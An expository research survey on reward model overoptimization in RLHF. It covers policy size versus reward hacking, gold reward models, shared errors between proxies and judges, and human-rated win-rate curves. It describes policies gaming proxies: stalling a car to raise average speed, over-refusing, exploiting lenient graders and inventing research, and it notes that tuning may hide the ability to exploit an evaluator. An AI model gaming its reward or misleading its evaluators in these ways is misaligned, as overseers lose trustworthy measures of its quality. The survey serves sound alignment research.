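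A policy's capability affects how many nats of KL divergence it needs to exploit the proxy. A policy that always gives one particular response has a KL divergence of −ln p nats from the initial policy, where p is the response's initial probability. Suppose a 20-token response gets a high proxy reward that it doesn't deserve. If a small policy initially gives each token a probability of 0.1, always writing the response takes 46 nats. If a larger policy gives each token a probability of 0.5, it takes 14 nats. Good answers also take fewer nats for the larger policy, though, so this argument alone doesn't show whose gold reward will peak earlier.

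### Two policy sizes against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy's gold reward rose less from its starting value to its peak. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the proxy-gold gap was almost the same size, although they note that one might expect the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, gave similar results.

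The smaller gain makes sense, because a better initial policy writes fewer poor responses for the reward model to filter out. The nearly equal gap is harder to explain. Gao and colleagues offer a hypothesis that treats training with human feedback as a kind of Bayesian inference. Exponential tilting reweights the initial policy's responses much as Bayes' rule reweights a prior. The initial policies had learned to imitate responses written by people. A larger policy may only model those responses more accurately, which gives it a better prior but no extra ability to exploit the reward model.

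The experiment compared only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, which is thin evidence for a general rule, and Gao and colleagues say that a closer look might reveal trends they missed. No policy was larger than the gold reward model, and the larger of the two was the same size. More capable policies may also game their reward models deliberately, which Gao and colleagues think could cause abrupt changes that break their trends. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a later study, cites the result to help justify its choice of policy. That is reasonable for policies of similar size and ability, but much less so for larger ones.

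### Abrupt drops in simulated environments

Gao and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt (2022), which found that more capable agents often got higher proxy reward and lower true reward than less capable ones. The study used four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Each had a true reward and hand-written proxies for it. Laidlaw and colleagues later reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators to test their penalties.

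In one traffic task, a policy controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The true reward depends on the average commute time, and the proxy is the average speed. Small networks merged the car, but larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp so that the cars on the highway didn't have to slow down.

An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the average speed. Suppose ten cars each have one kilometer to travel, and merging slows them all to 25 meters per second. The average commute is then 40 seconds. If one car instead waits on the ramp for ten minutes while the other nine drive at 30 meters per second, the average speed at any moment during the wait rises to 27 meters per second, but the average commute rises to about 93 seconds.

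Pan and colleagues varied capability in four ways:

- Model size: a larger network can represent more complicated strategies.
- Training time: a longer run gives the policy more chances to find an exploit.
- Action resolution: finer control, such as more possible settings for an accelerator, allows maneuvers that coarse control rules out.
- Observation noise: a policy that sees its surroundings more accurately can time its actions better.

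In some cases, true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the agent switched to a different kind of behavior. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions.

A small model, which isn't from their paper, shows how a gradual increase in capability can cause a sudden drop in gold reward. Suppose doing the task properly earns a proxy reward of 1 and a gold reward of 1. An exploit earns a proxy reward of 1.5 and a gold reward of −2 if it works, and 0 for both if it fails. The policy picks whichever option has the higher average proxy reward, and more capable policies succeed at the exploit more often.

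| Chance that the exploit works | Average proxy reward of the exploit | Choice | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.90 | Task | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 65% | 0.98 | Task | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 1.05 | Exploit | 1.05 | −1.4 |
| 90% | 1.35 | Exploit | 1.35 | −1.8 |

The switch happens when the exploit works two thirds of the time. Gold reward then drops abruptly from 1 to −1.3, while proxy reward passes through 1 without a jump. A developer who tested policies only up to the 65% level would see no sign of trouble in either curve. Pan and colleagues therefore propose detecting the change in behavior itself, which they treat as an anomaly detection problem, and provide several baseline detectors.

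### Why the two studies can disagree

Learned and hand-written proxies tend to fail in different ways. A learned reward model is probably slightly wrong about many responses, so policies of any size can raise their scores by shifting towards responses it overrates. The hand-written speed formula in the traffic task works well for most driving but is badly wrong about one maneuver, which a policy has to discover before it can exploit the error.

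Another difference is that Gao and colleagues began with language models that had already learned to imitate people, while the agents in the simulators learned their behavior from the reward. A good prior can delay a transition. Suppose that the initial policy in the small model tries the exploit once in 1,000 attempts, and that training uses a KL penalty with β = 0.05. The best policy then uses the exploit half the time only when the exploit's average proxy reward is 0.35 higher than the task's, which requires a success rate of 90% instead of 67%. The transition still happens, but more gradually, with the share of exploits rising from 10% to 90% as the success rate goes from 82% to 97%.

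The horizontal axes differ too. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL, while Pan and colleagues compared agents of different capability after training. Suppose two policies follow the same curve of gold reward against KL, which peaks at 10 nats, but one finishes training at 10 nats and the other at 40. Their results agree when plotted against KL, but the policy that moved 40 nats looks much worse when they are plotted against capability. Both studies could therefore be right about their own settings.

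### Language models of different sizes against one proxy

Three experiments from 2026 test larger policies than Gao and colleagues did, and they give three different answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found no effect of model size on how often the proxy was wrong when it newly marked a checklist item as met. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. The proxy, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers against a checklist during training. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers took the items that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel models rejected.

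The share of new credits that were wrong started near 39% for all three policies and rose by about 25 points. The quality of the grader mattered much more than the choice of policy. When GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, replaced GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share for the 7-billion-parameter policy stayed between 15% and 21%. Policies with equal shares can still do different amounts of harm. A policy that gains 1,000 new credits, 600 of them wrong, has a larger proxy-gold gap than one that gains 100, 60 of them wrong. Each configuration had only one training run.

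Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* that larger policies exploited the proxy less. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, which takes images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They wrote the rewards by hand. An outcome-only reward scored the form of the answer and strongly favored refusing, while an answer-aware reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. They used a model with 235 billion parameters to judge what share of the answers were reward hacking.

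| Policy size (parameters) | Hacking, outcome-only reward | Hacking, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger policies hacked less under both rewards, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in the simulators. One likely reason is that even the smallest policy can refuse everything, so extra capability isn't needed to find the exploit but may help the policy give good answers. Yao and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The problem remained at the largest size, where the judge rated 54.9% of the policy's answers under the outcome-only reward as worse than those the same model gave before reinforcement learning.

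The effect of model size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others for the same prompt, the hacking rate was 67% to 68% at every size tested. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that limits increases and decreases in probability separately, the rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With GRPO, it stayed between 48% and 53%. A researcher who used only DAPO would have concluded that size protects against hacking, even though it made no difference with RLOO.

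In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that the effect of policy size depended on the proxy. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write short stories. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, a 4-billion-parameter judge picked one, and DPO made the chosen story more likely. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it was right on 79% of held-out pairs.

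Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of judge. An Answer-Only judge gives its verdict directly, while a Thinking judge writes out its reasoning first. Thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often on stories written by people, but they were usually worse to train against, especially for the largest policy. Quality was measured in Elo points, which are rescaled Bradley-Terry scores in which a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. The table gives the difference between each policy's highest gold ratings under the two judges, and the last column converts this difference to a win rate.

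| Policy size (parameters) | Step at which gold rating peaked, Thinking judge | Answer-Only advantage at peak (Elo, 95% interval) | Win rate of the Answer-Only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end, about 460 | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | Near the end, about 460 | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4 billion | About 320 | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 8 billion | About 130 | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

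With the Answer-Only judge, larger policies got higher gold ratings. With the Thinking judge, larger policies peaked sooner, and the 4-billion-parameter policy overoptimized. Between steps 320 and 460, the Thinking judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

In *GOPO*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy peaked much earlier than the 4-billion-parameter one. This looks like a weakness that only capable policies can exploit, but the steps at which the policies peaked may partly reflect how fast each one optimized. Speed alone probably doesn't explain the difference, though, since the two models reached a given KL about equally fast. The KL data can't settle the question, because Raychev and colleagues have only processed values and couldn't fully reconstruct how those values were produced.

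They also compared different ways of dividing the same total number of parameters between policy and judge. With Answer-Only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than the reverse, with average gold ratings of 1,645 and 1,513 over each run's five best checkpoints. With Thinking judges, which were easier to exploit, the smaller policy and larger judge did better, 1,488 to 1,402.

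These results come from single runs, and the intervals in the table reflect only the set of comparisons, not variation between runs. The gold evaluator is an Answer-Only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the Answer-Only judges. Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories by 4-billion-parameter policies, and the Answer-Only policies won 42, close to an even split. They did not check the advantage for the 8-billion-parameter policy this way.

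### Separating size from training method

In these three experiments, researchers changed the policy's size while keeping the proxy and the training method the same. This is about as close as they can get to varying capability alone, though models of different sizes in one family can differ in other ways. Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. *SpecBench* (2026), for example, found that coding agents with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. Those agents also differ in their training data and methods, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

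*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tool-use tasks. R1-Zero is a version of V3 with additional reinforcement learning, so the two models are the same size. The exploit rates were 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. The benchmark's paper calls this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking, while the survey calls it suggestive. A difference of 13 percentage points with no change in size is a good reason not to attribute differences between unrelated models to their size. The survey draws no general conclusion about scale from such rates.

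*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied a more specific ability, predicting what the evaluator will accept. In its environment, both this ability and visible hacking showed a threshold as models got larger, and hacking appeared only in models with a measurable ability to predict the evaluator. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, instruction-tuned versions also scored higher on this ability than base versions in all three model families (0.74 versus 0.62 for Qwen, 0.68 versus 0.60 for OLMo and 0.82 versus 0.65 for Llama 3). The paper suggests that safety training can partly suppress hacking even as the ability behind it grows. A low hacking rate in a tuned model may therefore understate how well it could exploit the proxy under further optimization.

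## Larger reward models as the true objective

The experiments on policy size all needed a stand-in for the true objective. A common choice, which Gao and colleagues introduced, is a reward model larger than the proxies and trained on human judgments.

### From human comparisons to gold reward

In ordinary training from human feedback, people label the comparisons and judge the policy that comes out. Gao and colleagues gave both jobs to their 6-billion-parameter gold model. OpenAI had already trained this model on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions. The experiment had five steps:

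1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on responses written by people, which gave them the initial policy.
2. The initial policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model scored both. The response with the higher score became the preferred one. This produced 100,000 labelled pairs.
3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the other 10,000 to measure how well the proxies predicted the labels.
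4. They optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or PPO.
5. They scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

Gold reward can rise only through what the proxy learned from its 90,000 pairs.

The labels in step 2 don't reflect how close a comparison is. If the gold scores of two responses are 1.00 and 0.99, the second always loses, although the Bradley-Terry formula gives it almost an even chance. Gao and colleagues also tried sampling each label with the probability given by that formula, but the results were noisier.

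### Recentring and recalibration

The gap between proxy and gold scores on a plot can mislead unless the scores share a zero and a unit, so Gao and colleagues adjusted them. Suppose the initial policy's responses average 3 under the gold model and −1 under the proxy. If training raises the proxy average by 4 and leaves the gold average unchanged, the raw curves meet at 3 and show no gap. Shifting both models' scores so that the initial policy averages 0 under each reveals the gap of 4.

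The all-or-nothing labels also distort the scale of the proxy's scores. Suppose two responses differ by 0.5 in gold score, so the gold model's probability that the first wins is 62%. The labels always record a win for the first response, and a proxy that learns this well might put the difference at 3, which implies 95%. If it stretched every difference this much, its scores would spread six times as widely as the gold scores. The plot would show a large gap even if the proxy ranked every response exactly as the gold model does.

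Gao and colleagues corrected this after the experiments by multiplying each proxy's scores by a single factor, chosen to fit the gold model's probabilities. This rescaling can't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number does not move the point at which gold reward peaks, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the scaling. The table shows this for the noise-only case from the first section, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance. The last row is an approximation for gold scores with a variance of 1.

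| Scaling of the proxy | Gold gain per unit of proxy gain | Share of proxy gain that gold doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.50 | 50% |
| Same variance as gold | 0.71 | 29% |
| Fitted to the gold model's probabilities | 1.18 | None |

The fit shrinks the proxy's scores to allow for their noise, so noise alone doesn't create a gap between the proxy and gold scores. If the gold scores have the same scale in the fit and in the plot, a gap that remains after recalibration suggests errors that grow as the policy moves away from the initial one. Gao and colleagues instead interpret the difference between the early slopes of the two curves as regressional error. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with a proxy rescaled in this way, unless the scores are far from normally distributed.

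Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used the scaling in the second row, giving every reward model a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on a common pool of responses. They trained policies with reinforcement learning for 600 steps and found that 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. Some of that could be ordinary noise, which the recalibration would have removed. But in one run the unmatched share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, which a constant discount for noise can't explain.

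### Why use a model instead of people

Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 2,500 human comparisons for each point on a curve. Coste and colleagues needed 12.5 million gold scores for a best-of-n experiment.

Labels from a gold reward model cost little, so researchers can also vary the amount of training data. Gao and colleagues found that proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A proxy that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 pairs, 0.684 after four passes through the same number of pairs, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 pairs, so new comparisons helped much more than repeated ones. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization.

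Aouad and colleagues extended this work, using up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The highest gold reward that optimization could reach kept rising with more data, but more and more slowly.

According to Coste and colleagues, researchers choose a gold model much larger than the proxies to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture. How well this works depends on the proxy's size, since Gao and colleagues' gold model is 2,000 times as large as their smallest proxy but only twice as large as their largest. Size is also an imperfect substitute for human knowledge, because a person can look up a fact or try out a piece of code before judging an answer, while a larger reward model still has only the text.

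### Errors that the proxy copies from the gold model

The gold model imitates people imperfectly, and the proxy learns from its labels. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy learns to overrate them too, and optimization produces them. Both scores then rise, so the measured gap between them is smaller than the gap between the proxy and people's actual preferences.

Measuring against a gold model can hide much of the gap between proxy reward and true quality, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and the gold model adds an error with a variance of 0.5. The proxy copies the gold score, including its error, and adds another error with a variance of 0.5. True quality and the two errors are independent and normally distributed. Exponential tilting raises the mean of each score in proportion to its covariance with the proxy. At a KL divergence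 of 1 nat, proxy reward has risen by 2, gold reward by 1.5 and true quality by 1. A plot of proxy and gold reward would show a gap of 0.5, but the gap between proxy reward and true quality is 1.

If the gold model's error had been unrelated to the proxy's, gold reward would also have risen by 1 and the measured gap would have been correct. Independent error in the gold model only adds noise to the measured gap, but shared error makes the gap look smaller than it is. If the shared error is strong enough, gold reward could keep rising after true quality has peaked, which would hide the decline.

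This is the main limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge, since the gap they measure leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

That mismatch is easy to find in models trained on human choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tests reward models trained on crowdworkers' choices. In one test pair, the better response to a question about US presidential elections admits that it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. The worse response claims to have done the search and gives wrong numbers of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the worse response. If such a model served as gold, a policy that learned to invent research would appear to improve.

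The same mismatch can affect whole policies. Earlier in the project, many policies answered anything remotely sensitive with exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to optimizing too much for harmlessness, where these policies' scores reached the upper tail of the comparison data. A gold model trained on the same labels would probably have scored these policies highly too.

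A developer who trains on human labels faces a similar mismatch, except that the mistakes are the raters' rather than the gold model's. The gold-model experiment therefore reasonably simulates how a proxy departs from its labels, provided that the gold model is about as hard to imitate as people are. If the gold model, as another neural network, is easier to imitate, the experiment understates that departure too.

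### Shared pretraining

Two reward models can also make the same mistake on responses that no label covers, because they started from similar language models. Shared mistakes too make the gap look smaller than it is. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for every reward model, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

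Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters if the policy and the proxy come from the same model family. They used policies and proxies from three families (Qwen, Llama and OLMo) and trained every proxy on the same comparisons. After controlling for gold reward, a proxy scored responses from policies in its own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than proxies from other families did. Most of this advantage existed before optimization, and optimization did not enlarge it. At 4 nats under reinforcement learning, the unmatched share of proxy gain differed by 0.002 between same-family and cross-family pairs (95% interval −0.100 to 0.101).

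The result is only indirectly reassuring about gold models. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and the own-family advantage appeared with either one alone, so it was still visible when Qwen proxies were judged against a Qwen gold model. They did not test whether the gap itself shrinks when the gold model and the proxy share a family.

Choosing a gold model from another family doesn't guarantee independence either. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that language model judges can reward answers that consist only of punctuation or generic opening phrases, and that these errors can transfer between judges from different families.

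### Scoring responses far from the training data

The gold model was trained on comparisons of ordinary responses. As KL grows, the policy's responses become less like these, so the gold score becomes less reliable at the KL values where overoptimization should appear.

Figures from Bai and colleagues suggest that optimized responses are harder to judge, even for a reward model trained on some of them. Their final reward model correctly predicted crowdworkers' choices on 74% of pairs from their basic models, 70% from models that used best-of-n selection, and 67% from policies trained by reinforcement learning. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good responses apart.

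The resulting bias can go in either direction. A reward model that separates good responses poorly tends to give them similar scores, which flattens the gold curve. Before the peak, this understates the improvement and makes the gap look too large. After the peak, it understates the decline and makes the gap look too small. Systematic errors can also bias the curve in either direction. If the gold model overrates fluent, confident text, as in the election example, it hides harm. If it gives low scores to good answers in an unfamiliar style, it can produce a peak and a fall that human judgments would not show. A falling gold curve at high KL is therefore weaker evidence of a real decline than the same fall at low KL.

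### Splitting the human data in two

Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized policies against one, the train model, and scored them with the other, the test model. This gave them a separate judge without requiring a larger model as the true objective. *WebGPT* had used the same idea for best-of-n selection.

The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, all seven policies trained against a train model with 52 billion parameters. In the other, each policy trained against a train model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes scored every policy, giving 49 combinations per experiment. Bai and colleagues recentred each model's scores on several thousand held-out samples.

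The average scores from the training and test reward models agreed closely at first, then separated, with the test model scoring lower. When both models had 52 billion parameters, they separated after about 150,000 training samples. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest test model. Bai and colleagues conclude that training becomes less robust at higher scores and that larger reward models are more robust than smaller ones.

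After 200,000 samples, larger test models separated the policies more widely than small ones did. A small test model can therefore make policies of quite different quality look alike, which is a reason to use a large gold model even when the proxy is also large.

With the split, the proxy learns directly from people, so it doesn't copy the judge's mistakes through the labels as it would with a gold model. But both models learned from the same crowdworkers, and in both halves nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters. Anything that the crowdworkers consistently overrate appears in both scores, so the split reveals only the proxy's independent error, not the shared error in the earlier example. For this reason Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive.

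Two other features affect the size of the gap. Each reward model had only half the data, which probably made the train model easier to exploit and would enlarge the gap. The researchers also limited responses to 32 tokens in these runs, which left little room for padding. Some runs with smaller models became unstable and ended early, probably because small policies wrote text unlike anything in the comparisons, so the trend with model size is less certain for small models.

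### Later gold models and checks against people

Later experiments changed the gold model's size, its training data and its relation to the proxies:

| Study | Gold model | Proxy sizes (parameters) | Gold size relative to proxy | Same family as proxies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6 billion, human comparisons | 3 million to 3 billion | 2 to 2,000 times | Yes |
| Coste and colleagues | 7 billion, human comparisons | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 5 to 1,000 times | No |
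| Raychev and colleagues | 32 billion, Reddit votes | 0.6 to 14 billion | 2 to 53 times | Yes |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70 billion, a public reward model | 0.6 to 4 billion | 18 to 117 times | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Two of 8 billion, averaged | 1 to 1.7 billion | 5 to 8 times | In part |

Coste and colleagues take their gold model from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. Aouad and colleagues use the largest gold model and the one furthest from the proxies' family, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work. Raychev and colleagues warn that their gold model's agreement with Reddit votes on stories written by people doesn't show that it agrees with people about stories written by an optimized policy.

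Wang and colleagues went further in checking their gold scores, although their judges were language models. On 444 pairs, their two gold models agreed with each other 91% of the time, and the averaged gold score agreed with judges from another model family 85% to 86% of the time. The gold models may agree more with each other because they belong to the same series and probably learned from similar preference data. Wang and colleagues also checked for the familiar bias toward longer responses and found that the gold score preferred the shorter response in 55.6% of the training pairs, so it doesn't simply reward length.

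After ordinary reinforcement learning, the judges preferred the optimized policy's responses to the initial policy's 66.6% of the time, which fits the rise in gold reward. Gold reward agreed less well with the judges once gold scores were used in training. In one set of runs, a random 2% of training responses received their gold score instead of the proxy's, minus a large penalty if the proxy had overrated them. This cut the share of proxy gain not matched by gold gain from 41% to 20%, but the win rate rose only to 67.2%. A smaller proxy-gold gap therefore doesn't guarantee much better responses, and the gold model is no longer an independent measure of quality after a policy has trained on its scores.

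Checks against human judgment are rarer and test gold models less directly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the combined judgments of three language models with human choices between two Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The larger model's win rate was 66% according to the combined judgments and 63% according to people. The two agreed on only 74 of the 100 prompts, but their disagreements nearly cancelled out in the average. Under optimization, the disagreements could stop cancelling, because optimization favors responses that the proxy overrates, and a judge that overrates the same responses would then err in one direction.

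Bai and colleagues compared reward model scores with human judgments of optimized policies. Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models from different stages of training and chose between their replies. The reward model predicted much more improvement than the crowdworkers saw. A significant part of the difference arose because the two evaluations used different conversations. In the crowdworker test, the competing models had written all the earlier replies, whereas the automatic evaluation asked the policy for a single reply in an existing conversation.

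Adding up score differences may have exaggerated the predictions too. If a reward model scores A two points above B and B two points above C, it predicts that A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 98% of the time. The first two predictions can be right even if the third is wrong. The policies had also been trained against the reward model used in this comparison, so the test shows how far off the proxy's predictions were, but not whether an independent gold model would have done better.

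Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, replace the gold model with several human ratings of each item. In some of their tests, one rater's scores serve as the proxy and the other raters' average serves as gold. They reweight a fixed pool of rated items towards high proxy scores and measure how the average human rating changes. Using a calibration set of rated items, they predicted this change for other items more accurately than simpler methods that used only the proxy's alignment or only the ratings' reliability.

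However, they tested only KL divergences up to 0.10 nats, about half that of best-of-2 selection. When Choi and colleagues trained a policy with DPO and scored it with a reward model, the gain in score was about half what tilting would have given at the same KL.

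## Human ratings as the true objective

A gold reward model only approximates human judgment, so the most direct alternative is to have people compare responses from policies optimized to different degrees. Each policy's win rate then replaces its gold reward. Curves of human-rated win rate against optimization strength are rare, but two early ones cover summarization and question answering.

### Two early curves

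Stiennon and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, using a range of KL penalty coefficients β. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those Reddit users had written for their own posts. The final policy was 3.8 nats from the initial one with a β of 0.10, 9.4 nats with 0.07, and 19.0 nats with 0.05. Halving β multiplied the KL by five, not far from the factor of four that the formula for normally distributed rewards predicts.

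Labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries and that further optimization made them worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. The researchers print summaries from a policy at a KL of 250, which they describe as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though the rough gist of the post survives. This is overoptimization in the strict sense, shown without a gold model.

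The KL at which quality falls depends on the reward model. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy optimized against a later reward model, which was trained on more comparisons, reached a KL of 18 nats and still beat the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times that size, trained only to imitate the Reddit summaries, beat them 43% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also collected human ratings for best-of-n, up to n = 2,048, or 6.6 nats. Their proxies were several reward models and ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. The win rate peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, under ROUGE than under any of the reward models. They also report that labelers judged best-of-n and PPO policies to be of similar quality at the same average proxy reward, although the PPO policies had moved further in KL. Gao and colleagues later found much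 the same with a gold model, which is some evidence that their gold model's scores agree with human judgments in this respect.

The best-of-n curve in *WebGPT* covers less optimization. It stops at n = 64, or 3.2 nats, so it can't show where stronger selection would begin to do harm. The initial 175-billion-parameter policy was trained on about 6,000 human demonstrations. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers from this policy to a single one 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a policy trained by reinforcement learning to those of the initial policy 58% of the time.

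Nakano and colleagues replaced the raters in their other scaling experiments with the separately trained reward model that had predicted human preferences up to n = 64. They don't claim the model is as accurate after reinforcement learning, where overoptimization is most likely. The AlpacaFarm toolkit also includes a human-rated curve.

### How many comparisons a curve needs

With 800 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points. Telling two policies apart takes more comparisons because both win rates have sampling error. If each policy gets n comparisons against the same reference, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). For a difference of 3 points to equal two standard errors, n must be 0.5/0.015², or about 2,200 comparisons per policy.

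Even that is optimistic, because if the true difference is 3 points, the measured difference will fall below 3 points half the time and the experiment will not detect it. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons needed to detect the difference 80% of the time.

| True difference in win rate | Comparisons per policy, two standard errors | Comparisons per policy, 80% chance of detection |
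|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | 400 |
| 5 points | 800 | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 2,200 | 4,500 |
| 1 point | 20,000 | 40,000 |

Confirming a collapse in quality therefore takes few comparisons, but locating the peak takes many, because the curve is nearly flat there and neighboring policies differ very little. A curve with ten points, each measured with 2,200 comparisons, takes 22,000 in total, about a third of the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues released from their whole project. Doing this for eight reward models would take nearly three times as many as they released.

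Raters can also compare two policies directly instead of comparing each with a reference. When the win rate is near 50%, this takes about 1,100 comparisons in total instead of 4,400. But each comparison gives information about only one pair of policies. Putting all the policies on one curve requires adding up differences under the Bradley-Terry model, which risks the exaggeration seen in the tests by Bai and colleagues.

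The labels that Stiennon and colleagues later used to train reward models suggest how many human comparisons they could collect. They include 981 comparisons between the 3.8-nat policy and Reddit users' summaries, but only 215 for the policy at 9.4 nats and 208 for the one at 19.0. If the human-rated curve is based on similar numbers of comparisons, the last two win rates each have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and would have to differ by about 10 points to be two standard errors apart.

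### Disagreement between raters

Labelers in the summarization project agreed with each other on 72% of the pairs in the training data. Suppose that one summary in every pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

A = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of A = 72% implies that each rater picks the better summary q = 83% of the time. The raters' mistakes multiply each win rate's distance from 50% by 2q − 1 = √(2A − 1), which is 0.66 here, so a true win rate of 60% is measured as 56.6%. A true difference of 3 points between two policies' win rates is measured as 2 points, and detecting it at two standard errors takes about 5,000 comparisons per policy.

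Labeler agreement can also change with optimization. When labelers compared pairs of summaries from a single policy, they agreed 69% and 71% of the time for two policies that had not yet had reinforcement learning, and 60% of the time (with a standard error of 6 points) for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy after reinforcement learning. At 60% agreement, the factor falls to about 0.46, and a true win rate of 60% would be measured as 54.6%. A human-rated curve could therefore decline by 2 points with no change in quality.

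The calculation treats all disagreement between raters as error. But two summaries from a well-trained policy may be closer in quality, and then raters are right to split evenly. People can also reasonably differ about whether a summary should be brief or complete.

Raters' standards may also drift, which matters if researchers collect the points on a curve months apart. To check for drift, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the initial policy's summaries and Reddit users' summaries in most batches. The win rate stayed constant within noise.

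### A shared taste for length

Averaging over more raters reduces random disagreement but doesn't remove a preference that most of them share. In an earlier summarization project, which Stiennon and colleagues set out to improve on, labelers liked summaries that copied text from the source. They rated the resulting policies highly, but the researchers thought the policies were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers closely, and on one set of comparisons the labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time.

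"Learning to summarize from human feedback" corrects its win rates for length, because its policies learned to write longer summaries and labelers tended to prefer those. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the labelers' choice from which policies wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives a policy's win rate at equal length. The correction lowered the win rates of the trained policies by about 5 points, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of comparisons. A researcher could add the number of bullet points to the same regression to correct for labelers' preference for lists.

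The regression doesn't show whether a preference for length is a bias. On news articles, labelers gave the article's first three sentences an average score of 6.23 out of 7, and the reference summary 5.54. The three sentences were 50% longer, and adjusting for length cut their score to 5.68, removing four fifths of the difference. But the researchers read the 20 cases in which labelers most strongly favored the three sentences, and found that 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The labelers had good reasons in many of these cases, even though length predicted their scores.

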